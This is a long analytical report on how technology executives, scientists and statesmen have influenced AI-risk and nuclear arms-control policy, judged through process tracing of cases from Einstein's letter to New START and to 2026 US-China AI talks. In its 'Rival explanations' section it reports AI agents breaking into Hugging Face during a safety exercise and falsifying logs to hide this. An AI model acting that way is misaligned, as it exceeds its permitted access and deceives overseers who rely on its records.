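# How technology executives and public figures have pressed for AI existential-risk policy, and what it has done to US arms-control diplomacy

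## What the advocates ask for and how their influence can be judged

Since 2014 a number of technology executives, scientists, former statesmen and celebrities have told governments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end human life or leave humanity unable to control its own future. Some have asked for international limits on advanced AI like those the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated for nuclear weapons. In this report, an elite advocate is a person whose wealth, office, scientific standing or fame gives them direct access to heads of government, ministers or legislators. An individual champion is an elite advocate on whom a campaign alone depends to win over a decision-maker.

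By 2026 some of these advocates ran the companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier AI. One was Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Later that month President Donald Trump hosted Chinese President Xi Jinping in Washington. Their governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

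The dates give some reason to doubt that the appeals brought about the talks. Trump had already told reporters in May, on his way home from a summit in Beijing, that the United States and China might work together on limits for AI, as Kommersant reported in *Инструмент не для всех*. American and Chinese officials had also held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. Trump also refused the essay's main request. After the Washington summit, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But the warnings began before September, so an advocate could claim that years of them had prepared the ground, and settling such claims requires definitions and a method.

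### The danger and the demands

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity's permanent and drastic loss of control over its future. This definition is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, which Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) adopt in the law article *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. One fear about AI is that developers will build a system that plans and acts better than people do but has different aims from the ones they meant to give it, and that by the time anyone notices, nobody will be able to correct it or switch it off. A related fear is that people will use such systems to make weapons, especially pathogens. Druzin and colleagues find no scientific consensus on the probability of such outcomes and note that most of the experts who warn of them do not call it high. They argue that even a small or unknown chance of an irreversible loss justifies precaution.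 In a 2022 survey they cite, over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could trigger a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

People who share this fear ask for different things. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in January 2026 Amodei wanted lawmakers to start with transparency laws requiring every frontier company to disclose its safety practices. Anthropic has also argued that the government should have authority to intervene when a company deploys a dangerous system, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. An open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in development, which did not happen. The September essay favours deliberately slowing frontier development, and its international proposals rise in four levels from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to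 *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express. Other campaigns concern weapons that choose their own targets, or human control over the decision to launch nuclear missiles.

An advocate may succeed in domestic regulation and fail completely in arms control, or the reverse. Congress could pass a transparency law, which is domestic regulation, without consulting China. A pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches is arms control, but it does not limit the training of ever more capable models.

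### Instruments of arms control

Arms control consists of agreed limits between states on developing, holding or using a military capability, and also includes measures that only make accidents less likely. The least binding form is the unilateral pledge, which a government can make or withdraw on its own. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with Soviet cuts eight days later.

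A dialogue commits governments to talk. Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin promised one on nuclear risks and proliferation when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but the text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives no date or agenda. A hotline commits governments to slightly more, because someone has to build and staff it. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages travelled between them. Diplomats class hotlines, notifications and exchanges of information as confidence-building measures, which reduce misunderstanding without limiting any capability.

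The political declaration comes next. It is a public commitment by states that is not legally binding. At Geneva in November 1985, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin repeated the sentence in Shenzhen, as Ozimek (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*.

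Executive agreements are binding, but in US practice they do not require a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Interim Agreement of 1972, part of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), froze the number of long-range missile launchers on both sides for five years, and Congress approved it by joint resolution. The most demanding instrument is a ratified treaty with verification, which means each party can check that the other is complying. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and let inspectors visit the other's bases. It expired in February 2026.

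This order is only approximate. The 1963 hotline limited no weapons but rested on a signed memorandum of understanding, while Bush's 1991 pledge removed a whole class of weapons without being legally binding. States are also limited to commitments they can verify. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* gives two examples. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other states could detect them from a distance, but not underground. SALT limited missiles, which satellites can count. The rate at which an AI system improves its successors is not visible in this way, because a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering users' questions. This is an argument against the stronger proposals, but not a conclusive one, since inspectors inside a company could see what satellites cannot. Amodei's plan, as The Indian Express describes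 it in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, includes outside evaluators with employee-like access to each frontier developer. It is unclear whether Beijing or Washington would admit the other's inspectors to such places.

### Who makes American arms-control policy

The president decides whether to negotiate and on what terms. The State Department normally conducts the talks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023), the department also applies its Circular 175 Procedure, a list of eight factors for deciding whether an agreement should be a treaty or an executive agreement, and observers think the list leaves it a good deal of discretion. The Defense Department judges what the armed forces can safely give up and has to carry out whatever the president accepts. The National Security Council brings the president together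 with the relevant senior cabinet members, and its staff settles disputes between departments before they reach the president.

In practice, a different department can end up handling an issue. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent concentrated on the AI incident channel in his preparatory meetings with Chinese officials before the September summit. An advocate with contacts only at the State Department would have been lobbying the wrong department.

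A treaty in the US constitutional sense also needs the Senate's consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) describes the process. The president submits the text to the Senate, where it goes to the Committee on Foreign Relations. The committee can report the treaty to the full Senate or decline to act, in which case it stays before the committee from one Congress to the next. On the floor, senators may amend the text or attach reservations by simple majority. The final vote, on a resolution of ratification, requires two thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block a treaty when all 100 attend. If the Senate consents, the president can then ratify the treaty.

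The Senate rarely votes down an arms-control treaty. *Modifying Arms Control Agreements, and More from CRS*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that by 2015 the Senate had rejected only one in the period the Congressional Research Service reviewed, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. On three other occasions, it did not vote on a treaty it would probably have rejected. American negotiators renegotiated the terms in only one of those cases, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which delayed its entry into force by nearly 15 years. The two-thirds rule has most of its effect before any vote, when a president works out what could pass.

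Presidents can make international agreements without submitting them to the Senate as treaties. The Congressional Research Service cites a scholarly estimate that treaties account for less than 7 percent of the international agreements the United States has made since the era of the Second World War. Most of the others are executive agreements, most of which Congress authorised in advance by statute. According to Brookings (2020), arms control is one of the fields in which presidents have generally used treaties, although both forms are equally binding under international law. One reason is a 1961 statute that forbids any commitment to reduce or limit American forces except by treaty or with further legislation.

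Presidents claim the power to make political declarations without Congress, and the Supreme Court has never addressed the question. A non-binding declaration sometimes lays out the terms of a later binding agreement. But scholars have also observed that binding agreements declined as non-binding ones multiplied, so a declaration may just as well replace a treaty as prepare for one. An elite advocate who persuades a president can obtain a pledge, a dialogue, a hotline or a declaration, but a treaty also requires the votes of 67 senators, many of whom will never have met the advocate.

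### Channels of advocacy

Private meetings are probably the most valuable channel and certainly the worst documented. Leading technology figures attended Trump's state banquet for Xi in Washington, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, but their attendance doesn't show what anyone discussed.

Testimony leaves a public record, so anyone can compare the written statement Amodei gave the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2023 with later bills. Open letters require no invitation, and their influence comes from who signs them. Advisory commissions temporarily bring outsiders into government. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it until its final report in 2021. Commission members draft recommendations that officials can adopt as written, an opportunity that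 people who write open letters cannot count on.

Unofficial dialogue, which diplomats call Track II, brings together experts or former officials of rival states who do not speak for their governments. In March 2024, leading scientists meeting in Beijing as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety issued a statement that called for "decisive action" against catastrophic outcomes. Such talks let each side learn what the other might accept, and neither loses much if the other would accept nothing. Money takes longer to affect policy. It pays for lobbyists, election campaigns and research institutes whose staff may later join the government and write policy.

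### The four tests of influence

Judging this influence requires what historians and political scientists call process tracing, which means reconstructing the chain of events between a supposed cause and an outcome and checking each link for the traces it should have left. Alexander George and Andrew Bennett's *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences* (2005) gives a standard account of the method. Its practitioners classify evidence by how much it can prove, using terms that Stephen Van Evera introduced in 1997. A hoop test is one that a true explanation must pass. Failing it rules the explanation out, but passing proves little, as when a suspect turns out to have been in town on the night of the crime. Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports an explanation if found, but its absence does not refute one.

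The other source is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently: problems that need attention, proposals that specialists keep in circulation, and politics, meaning elections, changes of administration and the national mood. Occasionally the streams meet and a policy window opens, usually briefly. Policy entrepreneurs put time, reputation or money into a proposal and attach it to a problem when the window opens, but they seldom open it themselves. Kingdon also found that prominent figures such as presidents and members of Congress do most to decide which subjects get attention, while less visible people, such as officials, congressional staff and academics, mostly work out the options. For AI, this suggests that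 a famous advocate may get a subject onto a summit agenda but have no say in what the summit produces.

From these two bodies of work come four questions to put to every episode.

The first is whether the advocate had access to anyone who could make or draft the decision. This is close to a hoop test, but an advocate can fail it and still have influence, since a president may read an essay by someone he has never met. The evidence comes from calendars, witness lists and memoirs, though memoirs need care because people tend to exaggerate their own importance.

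Access alone proves little, so the second question is whether the policy contains what the advocate proposed. Amodei's plan includes trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments, and a dialogue with Beijing fits that description, but any official worried about AI could have suggested talking to China. A shared mechanism or phrase that is distinctive is much stronger evidence of influence than general agreement. In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told the United Nations that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Those words open a statement that scientists and company heads had signed four months earlier, and the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. It shows that the statement influenced a speech, but not that it influenced policy.

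Third, the proposal must come before the decision, and the decision must not already have been under way. The September 2026 essay cannot have caused the discussion of AI in Beijing that May, but it could still have affected what the two governments agreed afterwards.

The last question, whether the policy would have come about anyway, is the hardest to answer because nobody can observe a 2026 without the essay. An investigator can look for other causes that could have produced the policy on their own, and can compare similar decisions in which no elite advocate took part. The answer is often a matter of degree, since an advocate may have brought a decision forward by a year, or supplied its wording, even if it would have been made anyway.

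None of the four measures whether advocates are sincere, because advocates can change policy or fail to whatever their motives. Company heads who ask for rules attract suspicion of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them for their own benefit. Amodei acknowledges in his essay that people have accused him of it. He has also named AI companies themselves as a source of danger, in a January essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

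### Rival explanations

AI incidents are the most obvious alternative explanation to advocacy. VOA reports that in July 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. An event like that can alarm two governments without any advocacy. Amodei also gives the incident as one of his reasons for writing his essay. If the break-in prompted both the essay and the channel, the two would follow each other closely in time even though neither caused the other. However, the break-in cannot explain the talks in May, which came before it.

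Competition with China has been used to argue both for and against cooperation on AI. Kommersant reported that Bessent said in May that the United States could seek an understanding on AI because its companies were winning. In September, Trump gave the same lead as his reason for sharing nothing. In November, Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI days after Washington had moved to tighten China's access to advanced technology, as The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship allows. If he is right, the rivalry limits what the two countries can agree on, and advocates can at best influence what happens within those limits.

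Officials are easy to overlook because they rarely claim credit in public. Government departments were responsible for the 2024 Geneva round, and Bessent's 2026 meetings were part of routine preparation for a summit. If drafts or departmental papers show that a proposal was circulating before an advocate took it up, officials deserve the credit, unless they got the idea from an earlier campaign.

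Finally, public opinion can move a president who has no interest in what executives think. It should count as a cause only if polls shifted before the decision and there is some sign that the people deciding noticed, such as a change in how candidates talk about AI in an election year. This influence, too, can be hard to separate from that of executives, who address voters as well as presidents when they warn of extinction on television. A politician who then responds to voters may be acting on the executives' message without having met them.

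## Scientists and statesmen in nuclear arms control, 1939 to 2010

People who want international limits on AI often look to nuclear history for a model. In *Cold War to Code War*, ControlAI, which campaigns for such limits, draws lessons from the failed Baruch Plan of 1946 and the partly successful SALT agreements of the 1970s. Nuclear history is also a good case for trying out the four questions about access, content, timing and alternative causes, because historians have had decades to study the archives.

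### Warnings from physicists, 1939 to 1945

In the summer of 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build a bomb from uranium. He had no way to reach President Franklin Roosevelt, so he asked Albert Einstein to sign a letter. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, took it to the White House that October. Szilard and Einstein wanted faster research, a secure supply of uranium ore, and a permanent link between the government and the physicists working on chain reactions. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium within days.

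Access, content and timing all suggest that Einstein's letter had influence. But the committee started with only $6,000 for experiments and made slow progress. The United States did not commit to a full programme until late 1941, after British scientists had worked out that a bomb was feasible. Britain had begun the first concerted bomb programme, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of early nuclear diplomacy and its possible lessons for AI. The United States would therefore probably have built the bomb without the letter, though perhaps somewhat later. Einstein, who took no part in the project, came to regret signing the letter.

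The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had even better access but achieved less. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open negotiations on controlling atomic energy. In a memorandum for Roosevelt, he predicted an arms race and called for a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he gave no specifics about inspection, the order of steps, or what should happen to existing plants and weapons. Churchill disliked both Bohr and the idea. Roosevelt seemed sympathetic in person, but that September he and Churchill initialled a note that rejected an international agreement and called for enquiries to ensure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

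Bohr may still have had an indirect effect, because he had discussed his ideas at Los Alamos with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later helped write the American plan for international control. Officials were reaching similar conclusions themselves. At the end of September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime science policy, advised the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, that other countries could catch up within four years and that excessive secrecy could start an arms race. They recommended international inspection and the sharing of scientific information.

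In June 1945 a committee of scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, argued that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would destroy the trust that international control required. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island. Franck took the report to Washington but could not see Stimson, so he left it with an aide. Days later a panel of four senior physicists, including Oppenheimer, advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. Historians have found no sign that President Harry Truman read Franck's report, and if he had, he would also have had contrary advice from more prominent scientists.

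### The Baruch Plan

After Hiroshima, international control briefly became American policy. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, had hoped the bomb would give him leverage over Moscow. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he accepted a cooperative approach once he realised the bomb was not helping in negotiations. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Byrnes then appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, to work out what the United States should propose. Their consultants, led by Oppenheimer, wrote most of the proposal.

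The consultants thought inspection alone would fail, because a state could hide weapons work inside a legal civilian programme. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, so that any national government found operating one would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The authority would spread its plants among countries so that no state would gain too much if the system collapsed. Governments could still run power stations, using "denatured" fuel that the consultants wrongly believed nobody could turn into a weapon. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the plan's enforcement as resting on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

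Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, partly because senators trusted him. Baruch did not want to simply present someone else's report. His plan would leave mining and refining largely to private industry, under inspection or licence. He also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which could include atomic attack, and an end to the Security Council veto in atomic matters. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005).

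Moscow had several reasons to refuse. The survey would expose Soviet secrets while the Americans still had their bombs, and Washington could abandon the process before giving up anything important, an option Zaidi and Dafoe call a hidden American veto. The Soviets would have no veto over sanctions, which would be decided by a body where the United States could usually count on a majority. Stalin had also accelerated his bomb programme after Hiroshima and had little interest in stopping it.

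Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that disarmament come first. States would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, each country's own courts would try violators, and the veto would stay. The United States could not accept early disarmament on those terms. In the final vote in December, ten members supported the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

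Oppenheimer and his colleagues pass the first three tests if the outcome is the American proposal. They had access, the proposal rested on their work, and they wrote it before the government had settled its position. But they did not obtain an agreement. Baruch's changes made Soviet acceptance less likely, though a softer plan would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure had more than enough causes, including growing mistrust and conflicts of interest around the world, and find that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

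People have drawn different lessons from the Baruch Plan, whose name a current AI campaign has adopted. Congress published the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* as guidance for the second round of SALT. ControlAI blames the plan's failure on states' unwillingness to give up sovereignty. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, lends some support to that last reading, since it has much weaker powers than the authority Baruch proposed but still exists.

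### Norman Cousins and the 1963 test ban

Norman Cousins, editor of the *Saturday Review* and a founder of the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, carried messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev but had no part in designing an agreement. He visited Khrushchev in December 1962 and again in April 1963, when talks on a nuclear test ban had stalled over inspections. Khrushchev complained that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three inspections a year because he believed the Americans would settle for that, and that Washington had then asked for eight. At Kennedy's request, Cousins told him this was an honest misunderstanding.

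Back in Washington, Cousins urged Kennedy to make a dramatic offer of peace and sent ideas to Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen. In a speech at American University on 10 June, Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and said the United States would not test in the atmosphere if others did not. Negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty the following month. Cousins then helped organise a citizens' campaign for ratification, and the Senate consented by 80 votes to 19.

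Cousins had exceptional access, and his suggestions preceded the speech and resemble it. He had much less influence on the treaty's terms. His committee wanted to end all testing, but the two governments left out underground tests to avoid the dispute over inspections. Kennedy and Khrushchev also had other strong reasons to seek a treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both, Khrushchev was quarrelling with China, and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, was pressing Kennedy to negotiate. Cousins probably helped restore some trust and influenced the timing and tone of Kennedy's offer, but much of the evidence comes from his own memoir, so his importance is easy to overstate.

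### Adler's expert community

The political scientist Emanuel Adler attributes more lasting influence to a group than to any messenger. In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) he argues that an American "epistemic community" created the modern idea of nuclear arms control. An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy project. This one included economists such as Thomas Schelling, physicists, and strategists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. They disagreed about many things, and Adler describes them as several factions with common opponents.

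These experts gained influence because nobody had experience of a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders had to rely on the experts' theories about how one might start. They argued that each side is safer when neither can destroy the other's forces in a first strike, and that missile defences can be dangerous because they encourage the other side to build more missiles. Many generals thought this odd, but some of the experts had positions close to the president. Jerome Wiesner, for example, became convinced while working on a study of civil and military defence that the country could not protect its people in a nuclear war. He then joined President Dwight Eisenhower's science committee and later became Kennedy's science adviser.

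Adler describes what followed as a kind of evolution in which experts produced ideas, the American government selected some as a basis for negotiation, and those ideas spread to the Soviet Union and survived in institutions. The ideas spread slowly. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara explained the case against missile defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin objected angrily that defence was moral. Five years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited such defences.

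This is good evidence that experts shaped the content of policy, because limiting defences to reduce danger is a distinctive and counterintuitive proposal. It is weaker evidence against other causes. Missile defences were expensive and unreliable, many senators opposed them, and Moscow had reason to fear falling behind American technology. Those pressures could have produced some limit, though perhaps with a different rationale. On Adler's account, experts need a worked-out theory, colleagues in government and political leaders who choose their ideas over those of their rivals, while fame matters little.

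### Edward Teller and missile defence

Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, opposed arms control. In 1963 he told senators that the test ban would endanger the country, but the Senate approved the treaty. Ronald Reagan, whom Teller had known since the 1960s, was more receptive. In September 1982 Teller met him at the White House to promote a laser weapon powered by a nuclear explosion. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which he said would make Soviet missiles "impotent and obsolete".

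Historians disagree about how much Teller influenced Reagan's missile-defence speech. The timing is consistent with his influence, but Reagan had wanted a missile defence for years, a retired general named Daniel Graham was campaigning for one, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had recommended more work on defence a month before the speech. Reagan also wanted a non-nuclear system, and Teller's laser was nuclear. Teller probably made the idea look scientifically respectable. This was risky, because he greatly exaggerated the laser's progress, and the head of weapons work at his own laboratory tried in vain to correct him.

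SDI also shows that arms control is easier to obstruct than to achieve. Reagan could announce a research programme without the Soviet consent and two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty required. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down because Reagan would not confine SDI to the laboratory.

### Velikhov and the seismic stations

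The Soviet response to SDI was milder than it might have been, partly because of scientists. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had reviewed similar proposals from Soviet weapons designers and found them weak. He became a close adviser to Gorbachev after accompanying him to Britain in December 1984. His colleague Roald Sagdeev led studies that recommended cheap countermeasures instead of a Soviet copy of SDI, according to von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms*. All three took part in the events they describe and have an interest in presenting them as important, but much of their account is on the public record.

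In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited Washington to do the same. Reagan declined. Opponents of a test ban had long argued that Moscow could cheat by muffling explosions in deep caverns. Velikhov proposed a private laboratory to detect tests and said it would need nobody's permission. Frank von Hippel, an American physicist, recalls in Princeton's *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) that when he visited Velikhov in April 1986, Velikhov first asked him, "Got any ideas?" Von Hippel said he had found people interested in monitoring the Soviet test site, and Velikhov suggested inviting them to Moscow.

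At a workshop there in May, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that the NRDC and the Soviet Academy run seismic stations around both countries' main test sites. Velikhov spent a weekend getting government approval and then signed. Cochran says in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that Mikhail Gokhberg of the Academy handled most of the daily work. On 9 July, Americans arrived in Kazakhstan with seismometers that recorded higher frequencies than the instruments normally used to study earthquakes. The higher frequencies made it easier to tell an explosion from an earthquake. The teams also set off chemical explosions to measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves.

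The stations influenced the debate in Washington, but they did not cause Gorbachev's moratorium, which had begun almost a year earlier. In August 1986 the House of Representatives passed a measure to stop American tests above one kiloton if Moscow reciprocated, and von Hippel and colleagues say the display of Soviet openness had a dramatic impact there. The Senate took six more years to agree to a moratorium. In October 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President George H. W. Bush signed one into law as part of a spending bill that also funded a particle accelerator he wanted for Texas. The law required the government to seek a complete ban, and negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, though it has never entered into force. The scientists removed an important objection, but the end of the Cold War probably did more to change the Senate's position.

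The evidence for one person's influence is clearer in a deal that began at a 1991 workshop. Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested to Viktor Mikhailov, a Soviet deputy minister, that Moscow dilute uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as fuel for power stations. He then published the idea in *The New York Times*. Officials in the Clinton administration and Pete Domenici, a Republican senator, supported it. From 1993 to 2013 Russia converted 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, enough for roughly 20,000 warheads, and earned about $17 billion. Neff's proposal was distinctive and came before the decision, and no one else has an obvious claim to the idea. Russia's need for money and both governments' worries about theft also helped.

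In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista examines such contacts from Khrushchev's time to Gorbachev's. He concludes that foreign scientists and activists were sometimes crucial in moderating Soviet policy because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. Abrams (2001), reviewing the book, adds that they won a hearing because they and their organisations were credible. The usual rival explanation is that Reagan's military spending forced an economically weak Soviet Union to retreat. Economic strain was real and may explain why Gorbachev wanted to spend less, but it does not explain why he let American seismologists into Kazakhstan.

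Few outsiders could reach a Soviet leader, but when one did, the leader could change policy quickly because nobody below him could stop it. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista 1995) finds that after 1989 activists could campaign more freely but were less effective at getting policies carried out. In the United States, almost anyone could find a sympathetic member of Congress, but changing the law required a coalition.

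### Four former officials and New START

In January 2007, former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, former defense secretary William Perry and former senator Sam Nunn called for "a world free of nuclear weapons" in *The Wall Street Journal*. They also proposed practical steps, including deeper cuts to nuclear arsenals, ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and an end to the production of material for bombs. Because Shultz and Kissinger were Republicans with long Cold War careers, critics could not easily dismiss the goal as naive. Kissinger later turned his attention to AI.

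Barack Obama endorsed the goal as a candidate that year and made it American policy in a speech in Prague in April 2009. A year later he and President Dmitry Medvedev signed New START there. The op-eds plausibly influenced the speech, since Obama adopted both the goal and several of the steps, but he had been interested in nuclear disarmament since his student days. New START had a more routine cause, because the existing treaty and its inspections were due to expire in December 2009 and any administration would have had to consider a replacement.

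The former officials probably had their greatest influence in the Senate. Kissinger, Shultz and three other Republican former secretaries of state published an article in December 2010 supporting ratification of New START, and the Senate approved the treaty that month by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour. Obama had also promised large sums to modernise the nuclear weapons complex, which may have won more votes than any article. He never got the Senate to approve the test ban treaty, and the United States and Russia have not agreed to deeper cuts since.

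### How far the analogy with AI holds

Adler and Evangelista both treat individuals as effective only when they have a proposal ready before the opportunity comes, allies inside government and a leader willing to listen. The seismic project adds a fourth condition, a workable means of verification. Bohr had no detailed proposal and no leader willing to listen, while Velikhov, in Moscow, came close to having all four. None of these conditions depends on the physics of the bomb, so it is reasonable to expect them to matter for AI too.

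Zaidi and Dafoe point out other similarities. Early nuclear technology, like AI, rested on fast-moving science, promised benefits as well as dangers, and led many influential people to fear for human survival. Rival states were racing to develop it, and experts disagreed about what it would do. But Zaidi and Dafoe warn against treating the outcome of the 1940s as a general rule, because it is a single case that one large shock might have changed.

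The differences, including in verification from a distance, mostly make AI harder to control than nuclear weapons. Governments can police the uranium supply chain without disrupting much other industry, but AI is already part of the wider economy and the barriers to developing it are lower. A state that can retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. They also note that the debate over the Baruch Plan came after two cities had been destroyed. Advocates of AI controls have to describe a catastrophe that has not happened, and much of their case rests on theory.

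Better relations between the great powers could help efforts to control AI. In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe thought these relations were less hostile than those between Washington and Moscow after 1945, with more shared culture and information. Rivalry over chips and AI has since made that comparison less reassuring, though Chinese and American scientists still meet far more easily than their nuclear predecessors could.

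AI advocates are also in a different position from the nuclear scientists. Governments owned the bomb, so Bohr and Oppenheimer could only try to persuade officials. Private companies develop most frontier AI, so an executive who warns of its dangers can slow his own company's work without government approval. But he has investors and competitors to consider, and officials have more reason to question his motives than they had to question Bohr's.

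## Elon Musk's first warnings and the campaign against autonomous weapons, from 2014

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, was one of the first prominent executives to tell American politicians that AI might threaten human survival. He mostly asked for a domestic regulator. Researchers and activists started the first campaign for a treaty on AI, which concerned only weapons that choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Musk signed that campaign's two best-known open letters, so it is easy to confuse with his own effort.

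### Musk's warnings, 2014 to 2018

In October 2014 Musk told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". He said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, "maybe at the national and international level", according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, whose advisory board he had recently joined. He did not say what an international body would do. The following January he gave $10 million for research to the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Pueyo (2018) notes in a chronology attached to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* that some people saw the gift as an attempt to head off public hostility to AI.

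Musk wrote in April 2023 that he had also used his only one-on-one meeting with President Obama to encourage AI regulation, not to promote his companies. *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people 'like an asteroid'* (Mollman, 2023) adds that the two men had dinner in San Francisco in February 2015, though this may not have been the meeting Musk meant. Musk repeated the story in court in April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI (Tech Times, *Elon Musk Says He Warned Obama About AI Risks*, 2026), and testified that he "spent an hour" on the dangers of AI (Kastle FM, *Elon Musk says you can trust him on AI*). These accounts all come from Musk, who by the time he testified was trying to persuade a jury that he was serious about AI safety.

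If the meeting went as he describes, it had little visible effect. In October 2016 Obama's advisers published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines should have little impact on current policy. It did recommend that companies keep the government informed about progress in AI, including milestones they expected to reach soon. That resembles what Musk later asked for, but the officials had held public workshops with many AI researchers and could easily have got the idea elsewhere.

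Musk made his most detailed proposal on 15 July 2017, at a meeting of the National Governors Association in Rhode Island. He said that governments usually regulate an industry only after years of accidents and public anger, and that this would be too late for AI. According to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, he also argued that companies could not slow down on their own, because shareholders would ask why they were developing AI more slowly than their competitors. He said a regulator therefore had to make all companies pause until it was satisfied that the work was safe. GeekWire reports that he wanted a federal agency set up immediately, first to "gain insight" into the danger.

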